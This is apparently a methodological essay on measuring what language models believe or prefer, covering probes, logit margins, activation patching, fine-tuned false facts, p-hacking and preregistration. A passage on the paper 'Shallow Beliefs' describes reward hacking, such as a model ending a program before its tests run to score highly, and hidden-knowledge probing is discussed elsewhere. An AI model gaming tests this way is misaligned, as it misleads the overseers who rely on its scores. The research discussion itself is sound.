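Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the fitted cutoff. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%, while the order of the trials changed little (rank correlation 0.79). Letting the model reason first raised accuracy to 90.2%. No single cutoff on the original margins could reach that accuracy, so reasoning probably added information.

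The explanation also held for other prompts. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and option order, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93, while the AUC of the margin varied much less. The explanation did not hold when arbitrary letters stood for the answers. In one such condition, the margin of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 had an AUC of 0.03. The model separated the conclusions almost perfectly but matched them to the wrong letters, so changing the cutoff could not correct the error.

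### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

When a model's answers carry no information, comparing the margin with a probe helps to show why.

| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What recovers the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High | High | A different cutoff |
| Concealment | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
| Absence | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Neither of these |

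Qwen3-0.6B's problem was mainly miscalibration. Villuri and colleagues attribute the remaining gap of 0.076 between probe and margin to concealment. This may overstate the amount of concealment, because the probe learned from labelled arguments and could have combined information that the model never combines.

The second test of the diagnosis used a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model must verify its final position. With four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was little to recover. With two or three moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704, which suggests that the model had computed part of the answer and that the margin missed some of it. "Absence" here means that a linear probe found almost nothing, though a more complex probe might have found more.

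In larger Qwen3 models, the probe had almost no advantage on the logic task.

| Readout | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers (accuracy) | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| More probable of YES and NO (accuracy) | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margin with fitted cutoff (accuracy) | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin (AUC) | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe (AUC) | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

Villuri and colleagues counted replies that contained neither YES nor NO as errors. The 8B model gave 113 such replies out of 1,200, which made it look worse at logic than the 4B model when judged by written answers alone.

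These results are a good reason to compute the margin before claiming that a model has hidden knowledge. However, they come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, tested on artificial verification tasks in English. Every question had a known answer, and the models had no evident reason to conceal it. The results therefore don't show that the margin would reveal what a model had learned to hide.

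### Controls for probes

A probe can show that activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. The activations for "owl" may well encode that the word has three letters, but the model may not use that fact when choosing a favourite animal. Researchers have to check what information the probe has detected before they test whether the model uses it.

A probe may have picked up properties of the text instead of the model's beliefs. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and showed the model only the conclusion, a probe reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were present. Much of the signal therefore came from how plausible each conclusion sounded by itself. The premises mattered most where the invalid conclusion used the same words in different roles, and in those cases the AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

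In a separate experiment, the researchers had models write conclusions and tried to predict which were correct. For the 4B model, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, reached an AUC of 0.947, while a probe on the activations reached 0.818. Without this comparison, the probe's score could have been mistaken for evidence of internal knowledge of which conclusions were correct.

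The way researchers build the test set can also inflate a probe's accuracy. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects two earlier versions of the same paper. It examines whether the activations of a 2.6-billion-parameter model show which of two replies a person preferred. The first version reported 95.2% accuracy for a small neural network and 84.5% for a linear probe.

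The network's test had put the preferred reply first in every pair, and the network had learned to favour the first reply. When Kirin reran the test, accuracy was 94.9% in that order and 19.2% with the replies swapped. Averaging the scores over both orders gave an accuracy of 64.7%. The linear probe's test had reused material from its training pairs. The second version of the test fixed this but cut long conversations at the end, which sometimes removed the replies and left 7.7% of the pairs identical. With both problems fixed, the linear probe's accuracy was 61.5%. Choosing the longer reply is right 51.8% of the time on the same pairs, so the activations contain some information about human preferences, but much less than it seemed from the original figures.

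A probe also needs a test on wordings it wasn't trained on. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it write several lines before its verdict. At every token, they computed the margin between "yes" and "no". The margin settled on the final answer an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared, depending on the task. A linear probe reproduced the margin from the activations with a correlation of about 0.95 within one prompt format, but it did worse on formats that were missing from its training.

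The experiment also shows why it matters what a probe is trained to predict. In one task the model was right only 84% of the time, but the margin just before the verdict always matched the answer it then gave. A probe trained on that margin predicts the model's next answer, whether or not the answer is true. Zhang and colleagues describe the margin as a projection onto specified answer words, not as a belief independent of wording.

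### Interventions need a readout too

To test whether a model uses some information, researchers change its activations and see whether the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains a common method, activation patching. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations of one component, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with that component's activations replaced by the saved ones. If the model's prediction moves from Rome towards Paris, the component carries information that affects the answer.

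The size of the effect depends on the readout. Adding 2 to the logit of "Paris" can raise its probability from 0.2% to 1.5%, or from 15% to 57%, depending on where it started. The logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" rises by 2 in both cases. Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the logit difference most, partly because components add their contributions to the logits. The rank of "Paris" would not change in either case unless it overtook another token.

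Logit and probability differences can also rank two interventions in opposite orders, as in this fictional example.

| | Probability of Paris | Probability of Rome | Logit difference | Probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Patch B | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.39 | 0.03 |

Patch B has the larger logit difference, but it leaves 95% of the probability on other words and may simply have damaged the model. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the log-probability of each answer as well as the logit difference.

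The same scores help researchers choose between explanations of how a model works. Such an explanation is often a circuit, a small set of components and connections thought to produce a behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers replace the signals from the rest of the model and measure how well the circuit preserves the original output. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of the same size. In three of their four language-model tasks, they counted a circuit as better if it reproduced more of the full model's answers on new prompts. In the fourth, they counted it as better if it gave more correct answers.

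Among circuits found by automated methods, the worse circuit in a pair scored better on logit difference in 16.4% of pairs, on probability difference in 17.6%, and on a third measure, which compares the whole output distribution with the original, in 18.0%. The worse circuit scored better on all three measures in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, so agreement between them did not guarantee a correct ranking. The choice of replacement signals could matter more than the choice of measure. In a task about completing years, with circuits that the researchers had edited themselves, the worse circuit scored better on the whole-distribution measure in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts and in 53.4% when they were zeros.

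Geng and colleagues judge the scores by another readout, the share of matching or correct answers. In this readout, a tiny change near a tie can flip an answer. With replacements from other prompts, half of the wrong choices among the edited circuits lowered performance by one percentage point or less, though 333 of the 2,879 wrong choices lowered it by at least five points. The scores are therefore least reliable for circuits that perform almost equally well.

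An intervention can also succeed on one readout and fail on another. When Zhang and colleagues shifted Qwen3-4B's activations, the yes–no margin moved, but the written answer didn't reliably change. This result supports the claim that those activations influence the margin, but not that they control what the model says.

### When the question creates the belief

Researchers sometimes ask a model what it believed earlier in a conversation. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models secretly pick one of ten numbers or objects and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had picked. They took the answer as the model's internal belief at that point. GPT-4o's answer changed in 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with objects, and it changed at least once in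 every game.

Shkolnikov (2026) objects in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that asking a model about its choice may produce that choice. Suppose a model agrees to pick a number, replies only "DONE", and uses greedy decoding until someone asks for the number. Every run is then identical up to that question. If the model then samples its final answer and says 7 in one run and 3 in another, the difference can't have existed before the question.

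This argument rules out a choice that differs between runs, but a model could still compute a number the same way every time and store it in its activations, which it can use when producing later tokens. To establish this, researchers would have to decode the number before asking about it, then show that altering those activations changes the later answer. Shkolnikov accepts that models can contain such representations.

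Despite this objection, Luo and colleagues did show that models give unstable answers about their secret choice, though not that a stored belief changed from one item to another. They also trained one model to keep its answers to the probing question close to its first answer, which reduced changes from 37% of turns to 14%. Even with this training, the model may have no secret number until someone asks.

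Reading activations directly doesn't remove the problem if a language model does the reading. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, used an activation oracle, a model that other researchers had trained to answer questions about activations inserted into it. The activations came from Qwen3-8B as it answered a trick question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, so the right answer is to drive, but Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 replies. Jo tested whether the oracle could detect the recommendation before Qwen3-8B wrote it.

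Jo first tested the oracle on activations from text that already included the recommendation to walk. The oracle was right in only 2 of 16 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and in 11 when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" But the closed question also pushes the oracle to choose when the activations contain no answer. On activations from unrelated texts, such as recipes and computer code, the oracle answered "drive" in 19 of 23 usable readings. A reading of "drive" is therefore weak evidence, and the rate of "walk" readings has to exceed a baseline of 17%, not 50%.

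It beat that baseline. Just before the recommendation, the oracle's output was "walk" for 15 of 22 replies, including 5 of the 6 in which the model then recommended driving. Jo takes this as a sign that the model defaults to walking and that longer reasoning occasionally overrides this default.

But the oracle may also tend to output "walk" whenever the activations concern a short trip, and the recipe control can't rule that out. For the six replies that recommended driving, it output "drive" only three times, even when the text included the recommendation. At the very start of replies that recommended walking, though, it output "walk" in only 6 of 16 cases, so the topic alone doesn't always produce that reading. A better control would be a similar question to which the model confidently answers "drive", perhaps about a car wash 20 kilometres away. Jo calls the results preliminary, and they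 come from one model, one question and one layer.

### Facts implanted by fine-tuning

Researchers who have no answer key for a model's beliefs can implant a belief and test which measures detect it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes should be baked at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They fine-tuned the model on 40,000 documents that treated the false fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this fine-tuning with a system prompt that argued for the same false fact.

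For the open-ended measure, a second model judged whether free-text answers matched the false fact or the true one. The researchers also gave the tested model related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and argued with it against the false fact over several turns.

For the internal measure, they trained a truth probe on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They turned each question about an implanted fact into two statements, one with the false answer and one with the true one. They counted the fact as believed only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true statement as false. On a smaller model, they also tested a stricter "adversarial" probe, which they trained on many implanted and ordinary facts at once to find any difference between the false ones and the true ones.

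| Measure | False fact in the system prompt | False fact implanted by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions and related tasks | Model mostly uses the fact | Model mostly uses the fact |
| Challenges and debate | Model often gives it up | Model mostly keeps it |
| Ordinary truth probe | Mostly reads as true | Mostly reads as true |
| Adversarial probe | Detects it as false | Detects most, but not the most plausible |

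The table leaves out the most absurd facts, such as a new law of gravity, which often failed several of the tests. The ordinary probe gave similar results for both methods, although only the fine-tuned model reliably defended the fact when challenged. A truth probe used alone would have missed this large difference in how firmly the models believed the fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept facts from their prompts. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the resulting beliefs were less resistant to push-back than beliefs instilled by fine-tuning.

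The adversarial probe can also err in the other direction. Slocum and colleagues point out that a model may represent an implanted fact differently without disbelieving it. For example, their documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have detected this difference. Behavioural measures conflicted too. The model with the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

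A belief that passes many tests may still not affect later learning as expected. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) examines reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, for example by ending a program before the tests run. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in unrelated situations. Telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable prevents this wider misbehavior, so Jose and Stastny tried to implant the same idea beforehand with about 56,000 documents.

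The fine-tuned model expressed the idea more often than the original in multiple-choice questions, open-ended answers, related tasks and debates. But once it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models not trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents.

This doesn't prove that the model lacked the belief. An instruction that is present throughout training may work differently from an idea learned earlier, even a sincerely held one. Jose and Stastny also found that documents could steer later learning when they linked cheating to particular ethical views, a connection the model didn't already have. Their explanation is that fine-tuning adds new associations more easily than it overrides old ones. So agreement between multiple-choice and open-ended answers is not enough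 to predict how a belief will shape further training. To find out, researchers have to run the training and measure the model again.

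## What goes wrong when the measure is chosen after the results

A researcher who trains a model on texts about owls can easily collect dozens of measures, such as owl's margin over dog, its margin over eagle, its rank among 50 animals, the share of written answers that name owls, and a probe's score at every layer. Only some will have risen. Choosing which one to report after seeing them all can lead to two different errors.

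Choosing the measure after seeing the results can mislead readers in two ways. In lucky selection, the training did little or nothing, but every measurement contains noise, and the researcher reports the readout that noise moved furthest in the expected direction. In claim switching, the readouts measure different things, one of them really moved, and the researcher changes the claim to fit it without telling the reader.

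More data reduces the error from lucky selection. With four times as many independent measurements, the noise in each readout is half as large, so even the luckiest one is closer to the truth. More data doesn't prevent claim switching, which doesn't depend on noise. In the fictional example with five animals, training raised owl's two-candidate share against dog from 0.11 to 0.31 but lowered its share against eagle from 0.60 to 0.56. Both results are exact for that model and prompt, and a rerun would reproduce them. Suppose a researcher set out to show that the training favoured owls over other birds, saw the fall against eagle and published the rise against dog instead. The researcher would have good evidence that training raised owl's share against dog, but not that it favoured owls over other birds.

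Zhao and Zhong's study of teachers that loved two colours contains a mild case of this problem. The prespecified measure was a rank, but the main text presents the gap between the two colours' gains instead. The rank measures how strongly a student picked up both colours, while the gap measures how evenly it did so. Readers can see the change because the paper reports both.

The wording of a claim can also stop matching the measure. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) discuss a psychology paper that linked men's upper-body strength to their views on economic redistribution. The researchers had measured arm circumference, and two of their three samples were college students. Gelman and Loken point out that one scientific hypothesis usually corresponds to many statistical ones. The hypothesis "the model came to love owls" also corresponds to many statistical hypotheses.

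### How often luck produces a finding

A significance test calculates the probability that noise alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Researchers usually call a result significant if this probability, the p-value, is below 5%. A single test of an effect that doesn't exist therefore gives a false positive 5% of the time. With *k* independent tests of such effects, the chance of no false positives is 0.95^*k*, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^*k*.

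| Independent readouts tried | Chance of at least one false positive | Average error of the largest estimate, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.54 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.87 |

Readouts that come from the same answers are rarely independent. If two of them always cross the significance threshold together, trying both is no riskier than trying one. For five readouts, a correlation of 0.5 between every pair lowers the chance of at least one false positive from 23% to about 18%, and a correlation of 0.9 lowers it to about 10%. Trying two similar spellings of a prompt is therefore less risky than trying a written answer and a probe, whose errors are less correlated.

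Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated experiments with no true effect to measure how much such choices raise the false-positive rate. A researcher who tested two outcomes with a correlation of 0.5, and then their average, got at least one significant result 9.5% of the time, compared with 14% for three independent tests. In other simulations, the researcher could collect more data after a nonsignificant result, control for gender, or leave out one of three conditions. Each of the four choices alone gave a false-positive rate between 7.7% and 12.6%, and all four together gave 60.7%.

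"False-Positive Psychology" also reports a real experiment that shows how absurd the result can be. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, students who had listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than students who had listened to another song (p = 0.040).

Deciding when to stop collecting data based on the results also produces false positives. In another simulation, the researcher started with 10 observations per condition, tested again after adding each new one per condition, and stopped at the first significant result or at 50. This procedure gave a false positive 22% of the time. Someone who keeps sampling replies from a model, at almost no cost, until the preference for owls becomes significant is doing the same thing.

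### How much luck exaggerates an effect

The last column of the table shows how the size of the reported effect changes, assuming the readouts are equally noisy and estimate the same quantity. Suppose training raises the share of owl answers by 3 percentage points, and a researcher has five independent estimates of this rise, each with a standard error of 5 points. The largest of the five will average 3 + 1.16 × 5, or 8.8 points. With four times the data, the standard error is 2.5 points and the largest estimate averages 5.9 points.

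Correlation reduces this exaggeration too, because noise that all the readouts share moves them together and doesn't affect which one is largest. If every pair of readouts has a correlation of ρ, the figures in the column shrink by a factor of √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, the largest of five estimates lies 0.82 standard errors above the truth instead of 1.16.

Larger samples don't lower the false-positive rates in the middle column, because a significance test already accounts for sample size. A researcher who tries five readouts on a huge sample still has a 23% chance of a false positive, but the false effect will be tiny. This is one reason to report the size of an effect as well as its p-value.

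*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this exaggeration in Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving maths problems. In each round, a program scored four rewrites on a small set of items and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. When the program used the same 16 items in every round, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on items it had never used for selection. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. In a separate analysis with 16 items, the top-scoring rewrite's true advantage over the average rewrite was 1% to 51% of its measured advantage.

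These tasks had correct answers, so Hu and Tang could measure the error. A researcher who tries several prompts and keeps the one that produces the strongest preference for owls does much the same thing, but usually has no correct answers to check against.

Results can be exaggerated even when there is only one readout. Hu and Tang calculate what happens when a change makes a model worse by one standard error and the program accepts it only if it appears to help. The measured effects of accepted changes are too high by an average of 1.53 standard errors, so the changes look like improvements of about half a standard error. A journal that publishes only positive results from a single readout would create the same bias.

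### How many results a study could have reported

The number of possible measures grows by multiplication. A fictional but ordinary study of owl preferences might include these choices:

| Type of readout | Choices | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers | 5 prompts × 3 sets of options × 3 parsers × 3 models | 135 |
| Scored answers | 5 prompts × 3 candidate sets × 4 readouts × 3 models | 180 |
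| Probes | 5 prompts × 2 training sets × 32 layers × 3 models | 960 |

That makes 1,275 combinations. If the training had no effect, about 64 would still be significant at the 5% level on average. Correlation between the combinations doesn't change this average, but it makes the significant results more likely to cluster, for example in ten neighbouring layers. Such a cluster can look like confirmation.

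Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, explains why such searches are a particular danger in this field. Psychologists also have many choices, but they must recruit and pay people for each new experiment. Machine learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but fixed test sets and standard metrics leave less to choose. Behavioural experiments on language models leave many choices open, and trying another configuration may take only seconds and cost cents. Changing the readout is often even quicker and cheaper, because a researcher who has saved the token probabilities can compute the share, the margin or the rank with one line of code.

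The search is also hard to detect, because a paper can present one prompt without mentioning the dozens tried first, or one parsing rule without the rules the researchers abandoned. Vaccaro notes that publishing the code doesn't solve this, because it lets others reproduce only the choices the researcher kept.

This problem can arise without dishonesty. Simmons and colleagues attribute it to ambiguity about the best analysis, combined with the wish to find something. Gelman and Loken argue that it can occur even when a researcher runs a single test. They write a test as *T*(*y*; φ), where *y* is the data and φ stands for all the choices about how to analyse them. They think most researchers run one test whose details depend on the data, so it is really *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)). This differs from a proper test, in which the researcher fixes φ in advance, and from a fishing expedition, in which the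 researcher tries many values of φ and reports the best result.

For example, a researcher might plot five readouts, notice that the rank changed most, and test only the rank. If the researcher always tests whichever readout changed most, the false-positive rate is the same 23% as for someone who tests all five, because the researcher has already used the plot to compare them. The choice will seem principled, since a rank has real advantages over a share against one rival, but the researcher would have thought of the share's advantages if the share had changed most instead. Gelman and Loken cite a related argument by Humphreys and colleagues that a researcher may reason, perhaps correctly, that the measure with a significant result is probably the least noisy, and then mistakenly draw conclusions from that measure alone.

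### Evidence from experiments on language models

Vaccaro tested how much such choices can change a result in experiments on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift towards a number mentioned beforehand. The experiments covered all 2,430 combinations of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for handling outliers. On an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. Depending on the combination chosen, a researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse of anchoring.

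The range doesn't show how much of this was luck. Models and questions may really differ in how much anchoring they produce, and if so, much of the spread would remain with more data. Vaccaro presents the experiment as an illustration and makes no claim about whether anchoring in models is real. But the experiment shows how the result of a search can look like a robustness check. There are 84 ways to choose three models out of nine, so a paper that finds an effect "in three models from different families" is much less convincing if its authors tried all nine and reported only those three.

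Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, used two tasks where they knew there was no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether people or AI had written 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories, though neither the earlier nor the later day tended to have fewer. They tried 11 configurations of prompt, format and sampling settings on 20 models. They counted a false effect if a model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written, or chose the later day in at least 53% of pairs. They found false effects in 23 combinations of model and configuration for the reviews and 44 for the diaries.

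They then checked whether each false effect appeared with the same configuration on the next model released. It did not appear in 17 of the 23 cases (73.9%) and 32 of the 44 (72.7%).

The diary results look like lucky selection. A rate of 53% could easily arise by chance with 100 pairs, and Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional test would require 59%, which only two combinations reached. Their table contains 184 valid combinations for this task, and the 44 are 24% of them. If false effects in one model were unrelated to those in the next, about 76% of the 44 would have failed to reappear, which is close to what happened.

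Some of the review results have a different cause, which is that presenting reviews in batches changed what the instrument measured. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI-written in the eight configurations that presented them one at a time, but 11% to 13% in the three that presented ten at once. This difference is too consistent to be luck, and a larger collection of reviews would probably have shown it too. Anyone who reran the batched version on the same model would get a similar number and might take it for a successful replication.

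### When comparing metrics is legitimate

Researchers often have to compare readouts because nobody knows in advance which will work. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) did this openly in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*. They wanted to find the circuit a model uses to distinguish people from inanimate causes. For instance, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for one like "storm". Neither prompt has a single correct next word, so they scored hundreds of nouns of each kind.

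The researchers compared three metrics before looking for circuits. The first was the average logit of all the person nouns minus the average logit of all the inanimate nouns. The second was the same difference for only the highest-scoring nouns in each set, and the third was a difference in average probability. They chose the first because it covered the complete sets and was stable across models, while the probability differences fell within a narrow range. An appendix shows the distributions for all three.

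This procedure is reasonable for a study of circuits. Punzo and colleagues chose the metric before they knew which circuit it would lead to, so they couldn't pick the metric with the neatest result. But when comparing metrics, they also looked at how often the models succeeded under each one. If the main claim had been that models distinguish people from things, choosing the metric with the most successes would have biased the answer.

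With three metrics and 9,532 sentence pairs, the bias from luck would have been small, less than half a percentage point if the pairs were independent. They aren't, because they recombine a limited stock of nouns and verbs. Lin lists treating dependent observations as independent, called pseudoreplication, among the common failures in psychological research on language models. It makes standard errors too small, so a test at the 5% level produces false positives more than 5% of the time, even without any selection among metrics.

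What the metric measures matters more here. An average over all nouns gives "lawyer" as much weight as "captain" after "The ship was maneuvered by the", although only "captain" is a likely continuation. The choice of metric also determined which sentences the study examined, because for each model the researchers kept only the 45% to 50% of pairs on which it succeeded by that metric. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits depend on the metric, and searching for circuits under all three metrics would show how much.

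Researchers can legitimately choose a readout for its stability or coverage, or because it detects an effect they planted. They can also choose the readout that shows the largest effect of interest, provided that the final estimate comes from data they didn't use to make that choice and the claim describes what the readout measures. In both cases, readers need to know which alternatives the researchers rejected and why.

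### What each remedy cures

A multiplicity correction makes the threshold for significance stricter as the number of tests grows. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so with five tests, a p-value must be below 1% to count as significant. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, however the tests are correlated. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by five, the next with 5% divided by four, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that isn't below its limit. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. It compares the five p-values, from smallest to largest, with limits of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. It then finds the largest p-value that is below its limit and counts that result, and every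 result with a smaller p-value, as significant.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

In this fictional example, one result passes the Bonferroni correction, two pass Holm, and four pass Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm suits a study in which a change in any readout would count as success. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a screening study, such as a search through many layers for ones to examine further, though its standard form assumes that the tests are independent or positively related.

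All three can be too strict when readouts are strongly correlated. A permutation test avoids this. Suppose a researcher has ten models trained on owl texts and ten trained on gardening texts. They shuffle the labels "owl" and "gardening" thousands of times. After each shuffle, they compute the difference between the two groups on every readout, in units of its standard error, and record the largest. If the largest difference under the true labels exceeds 95% of the recorded values, it is significant after allowing for the search. The shuffled data contain the same correlations between readouts as the real data, so the test needs no assumption about them.

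Corrections for multiple testing fix the p-values, but the largest of five estimates is still too large by an average of 1.16 standard errors. They also cover only the tests that the researcher can list. In 2016 the American Statistical Association stated that a p-value can't support valid conclusions unless readers know how many analyses the researchers ran, and which ones. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, replied that readers must also know which analyses the researchers would have run if the data had been different.

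Held-out data can also correct the estimated size of the effect. The researcher explores one part of the data freely, chooses a readout, and computes it once on the rest. Lin recommends the same split for prompts, with one set of cases for refining the wording and another for testing it. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and final instructions on 64 fresh items removed the average bias, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points because the sample was small. Held-out data stay useful only until someone uses their results to make further choices.

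What to hold out depends on the claim. To test whether training on owl texts changes models, a researcher needs fresh training runs, not just fresh replies from the same trained model, because the first run's result may have been due to chance. Thomas and colleagues propose using the next model to be released as the held-out case. This works well when the model is a tool for measuring something else, such as calories, but less well when the model itself is being studied, since the next model may lack a preference that Claude Sonnet 4.6 really has.

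The remaining remedy is to report the results of every defensible combination of choices. Researchers call this a multiverse analysis, and they call a plot of the results in order of size a specification curve. This exposes lucky selection, because readers can see whether the reported effect is typical or extreme. The researcher still needs a permutation test for the whole set, because if 200 of 1,275 combinations are significant, they may be nearly identical analyses of one lucky sample. A researcher can also pad the set with minor variants of a favourable result. Simmons and colleagues ask for less disclosure. They want researchers to list all the variables and conditions in the study, and suggest adding the word "only" to show that the list is complete.

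Neither corrections nor held-out data prevent claim switching. Owl's share against dog would rise on held-out prompts too, and the increase would pass any correction if the sample were large enough. A multiverse analysis helps only if the researcher groups the results by the claim they bear on. An average of owl's margins against dog and eagle wouldn't measure either comparison, while separate curves would show that owl gained on dog but not on eagle. Even then, readers can't tell which comparison the study set out to make unless the researcher recorded it before seeing the results.

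## Registering the primary measure in advance

Researchers can show which comparison a study set out to make by registering its hypothesis, measure and analysis rules before they collect the data. Medical researchers have long done this for clinical trials, and psychologists took it up more recently in response to failed replications. In a large 2015 replication project, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did, and their effects were about half as large. Vaccaro, who argues that researchers should also register experiments on AI agents, cites evidence that registered studies report smaller effects and more null results than unregistered ones. We would expect this if registration stops researchers from picking their best result, but researchers who register may also be more careful in other ways.

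### From pilot to registered test

Before looking at any results, the researcher divides the material into pilot items and test items. The researcher can then explore freely with the pilot items, trying different wordings, rival animals and readouts. In a study of training, the pilot also needs its own training runs so that the final test can use new ones.

The pilot has to show that the measure can work. The researcher repeats the measurement under identical conditions to see how much it varies, then tries it on a case with a known answer, such as a model trained on the sentence "My favorite animal is the owl". If owl's margin doesn't rise in that model, the measure won't detect anything subtler.

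Next, the researcher writes the claim in one sentence and chooses a measure to fit it. "Training favoured owls over other birds" requires a margin over another bird, while "owl became one of the model's favourite animals" requires a rank. Only one readout can be primary, even if several seem equally good. The others are secondary measures, which add detail but can't establish the main claim if the primary measure doesn't support it.

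Researchers then specify everything that could change the measured value. Vaccaro's template has fields for the exact model version (gpt-4-0125-preview rather than "GPT-4", for example), the verbatim prompts, the temperature, the random seeds, and the limits on length and retries. Researchers add the date of access for a hosted model, or a hash of the model file (a short code that changes if the file does) for a downloaded one. They also state how they will treat refusals and malformed answers. If a second model scores the replies, they give its version and prompt too. A study of preferences also needs to specify the set of candidate answers, including spellings, and the position at which it reads the probabilities.

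The template also asks for the history of the pilot, including how many prompts and models the researchers tried and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying fifteen wordings is not wrong, but readers should know that the researchers may have chosen the registered wording because it gave the answer they expected.

When a design depends on results that researchers don't have yet, they can register in advance what they will do for each possible result. In Vaccaro's example, they add 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and switch to harder items from a reserve set if it is above 90%.

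The researcher deposits the finished document in a public registry, such as OSF Registries or AsPredicted, then runs the test once on the unseen items. The researcher logs any deviation with its date, the reason, and whether they had already seen results. If a deviation changes the result, the paper should report the result with and without the deviation.

### A sample registration

This fictional registration uses the margin of owl over eagle as the primary measure. It assumes a pilot in which the margin had a standard deviation of 0.30 across training runs.

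| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Training the model on texts about owls raises its preference for owls over eagles, compared with training it on texts about gardening. |
| Pilot history | Six training runs, nine prompts, four readouts. No run for the final test has started. |
| Models | One open-weight model, identified by its file hash. Ten new owl runs and ten new gardening runs, with equal amounts of text and the seeds in the attached list. |
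| Prompts | The 20 new wordings in the attached file, each followed by the answer stem "My favorite animal is the". |
| Primary measure | ln *p*(owl) − ln *p*(eagle), averaged over the 20 prompts. Each probability is the sum for all spellings in the attached list. Each trained model counts as one observation. |
| Decoding | No sampling. Probabilities at temperature 1, with the attached software versions. |
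| Exclusions | A run that crashes gets the next unused seed. All prompts stay in. If the 50 animals in the attached list together have an average probability below 0.10 in either group, the study gives no verdict. |
| Decision rule | Owl group's mean minus gardening group's mean, with a 95% confidence interval from a *t*-test. The data support the claim if the whole interval is above 0. They rule out a difference of 0.40 or more if the whole interval is below 0.40. |
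| Secondary measure | Owl's rank by probability among the 50 animals, averaged over prompts and compared between groups in the same way. |
| Checks | The average log-probabilities of owl and eagle, reported separately. |

The registration also states what the researcher will conclude from each combination of results.

| Margin | Rank | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | Improves | Training favoured owls over eagles, and owl rose among animals in general. |
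| Supports the claim | No clear change | Training favoured owls over eagles. The study makes no claim about animals in general. |
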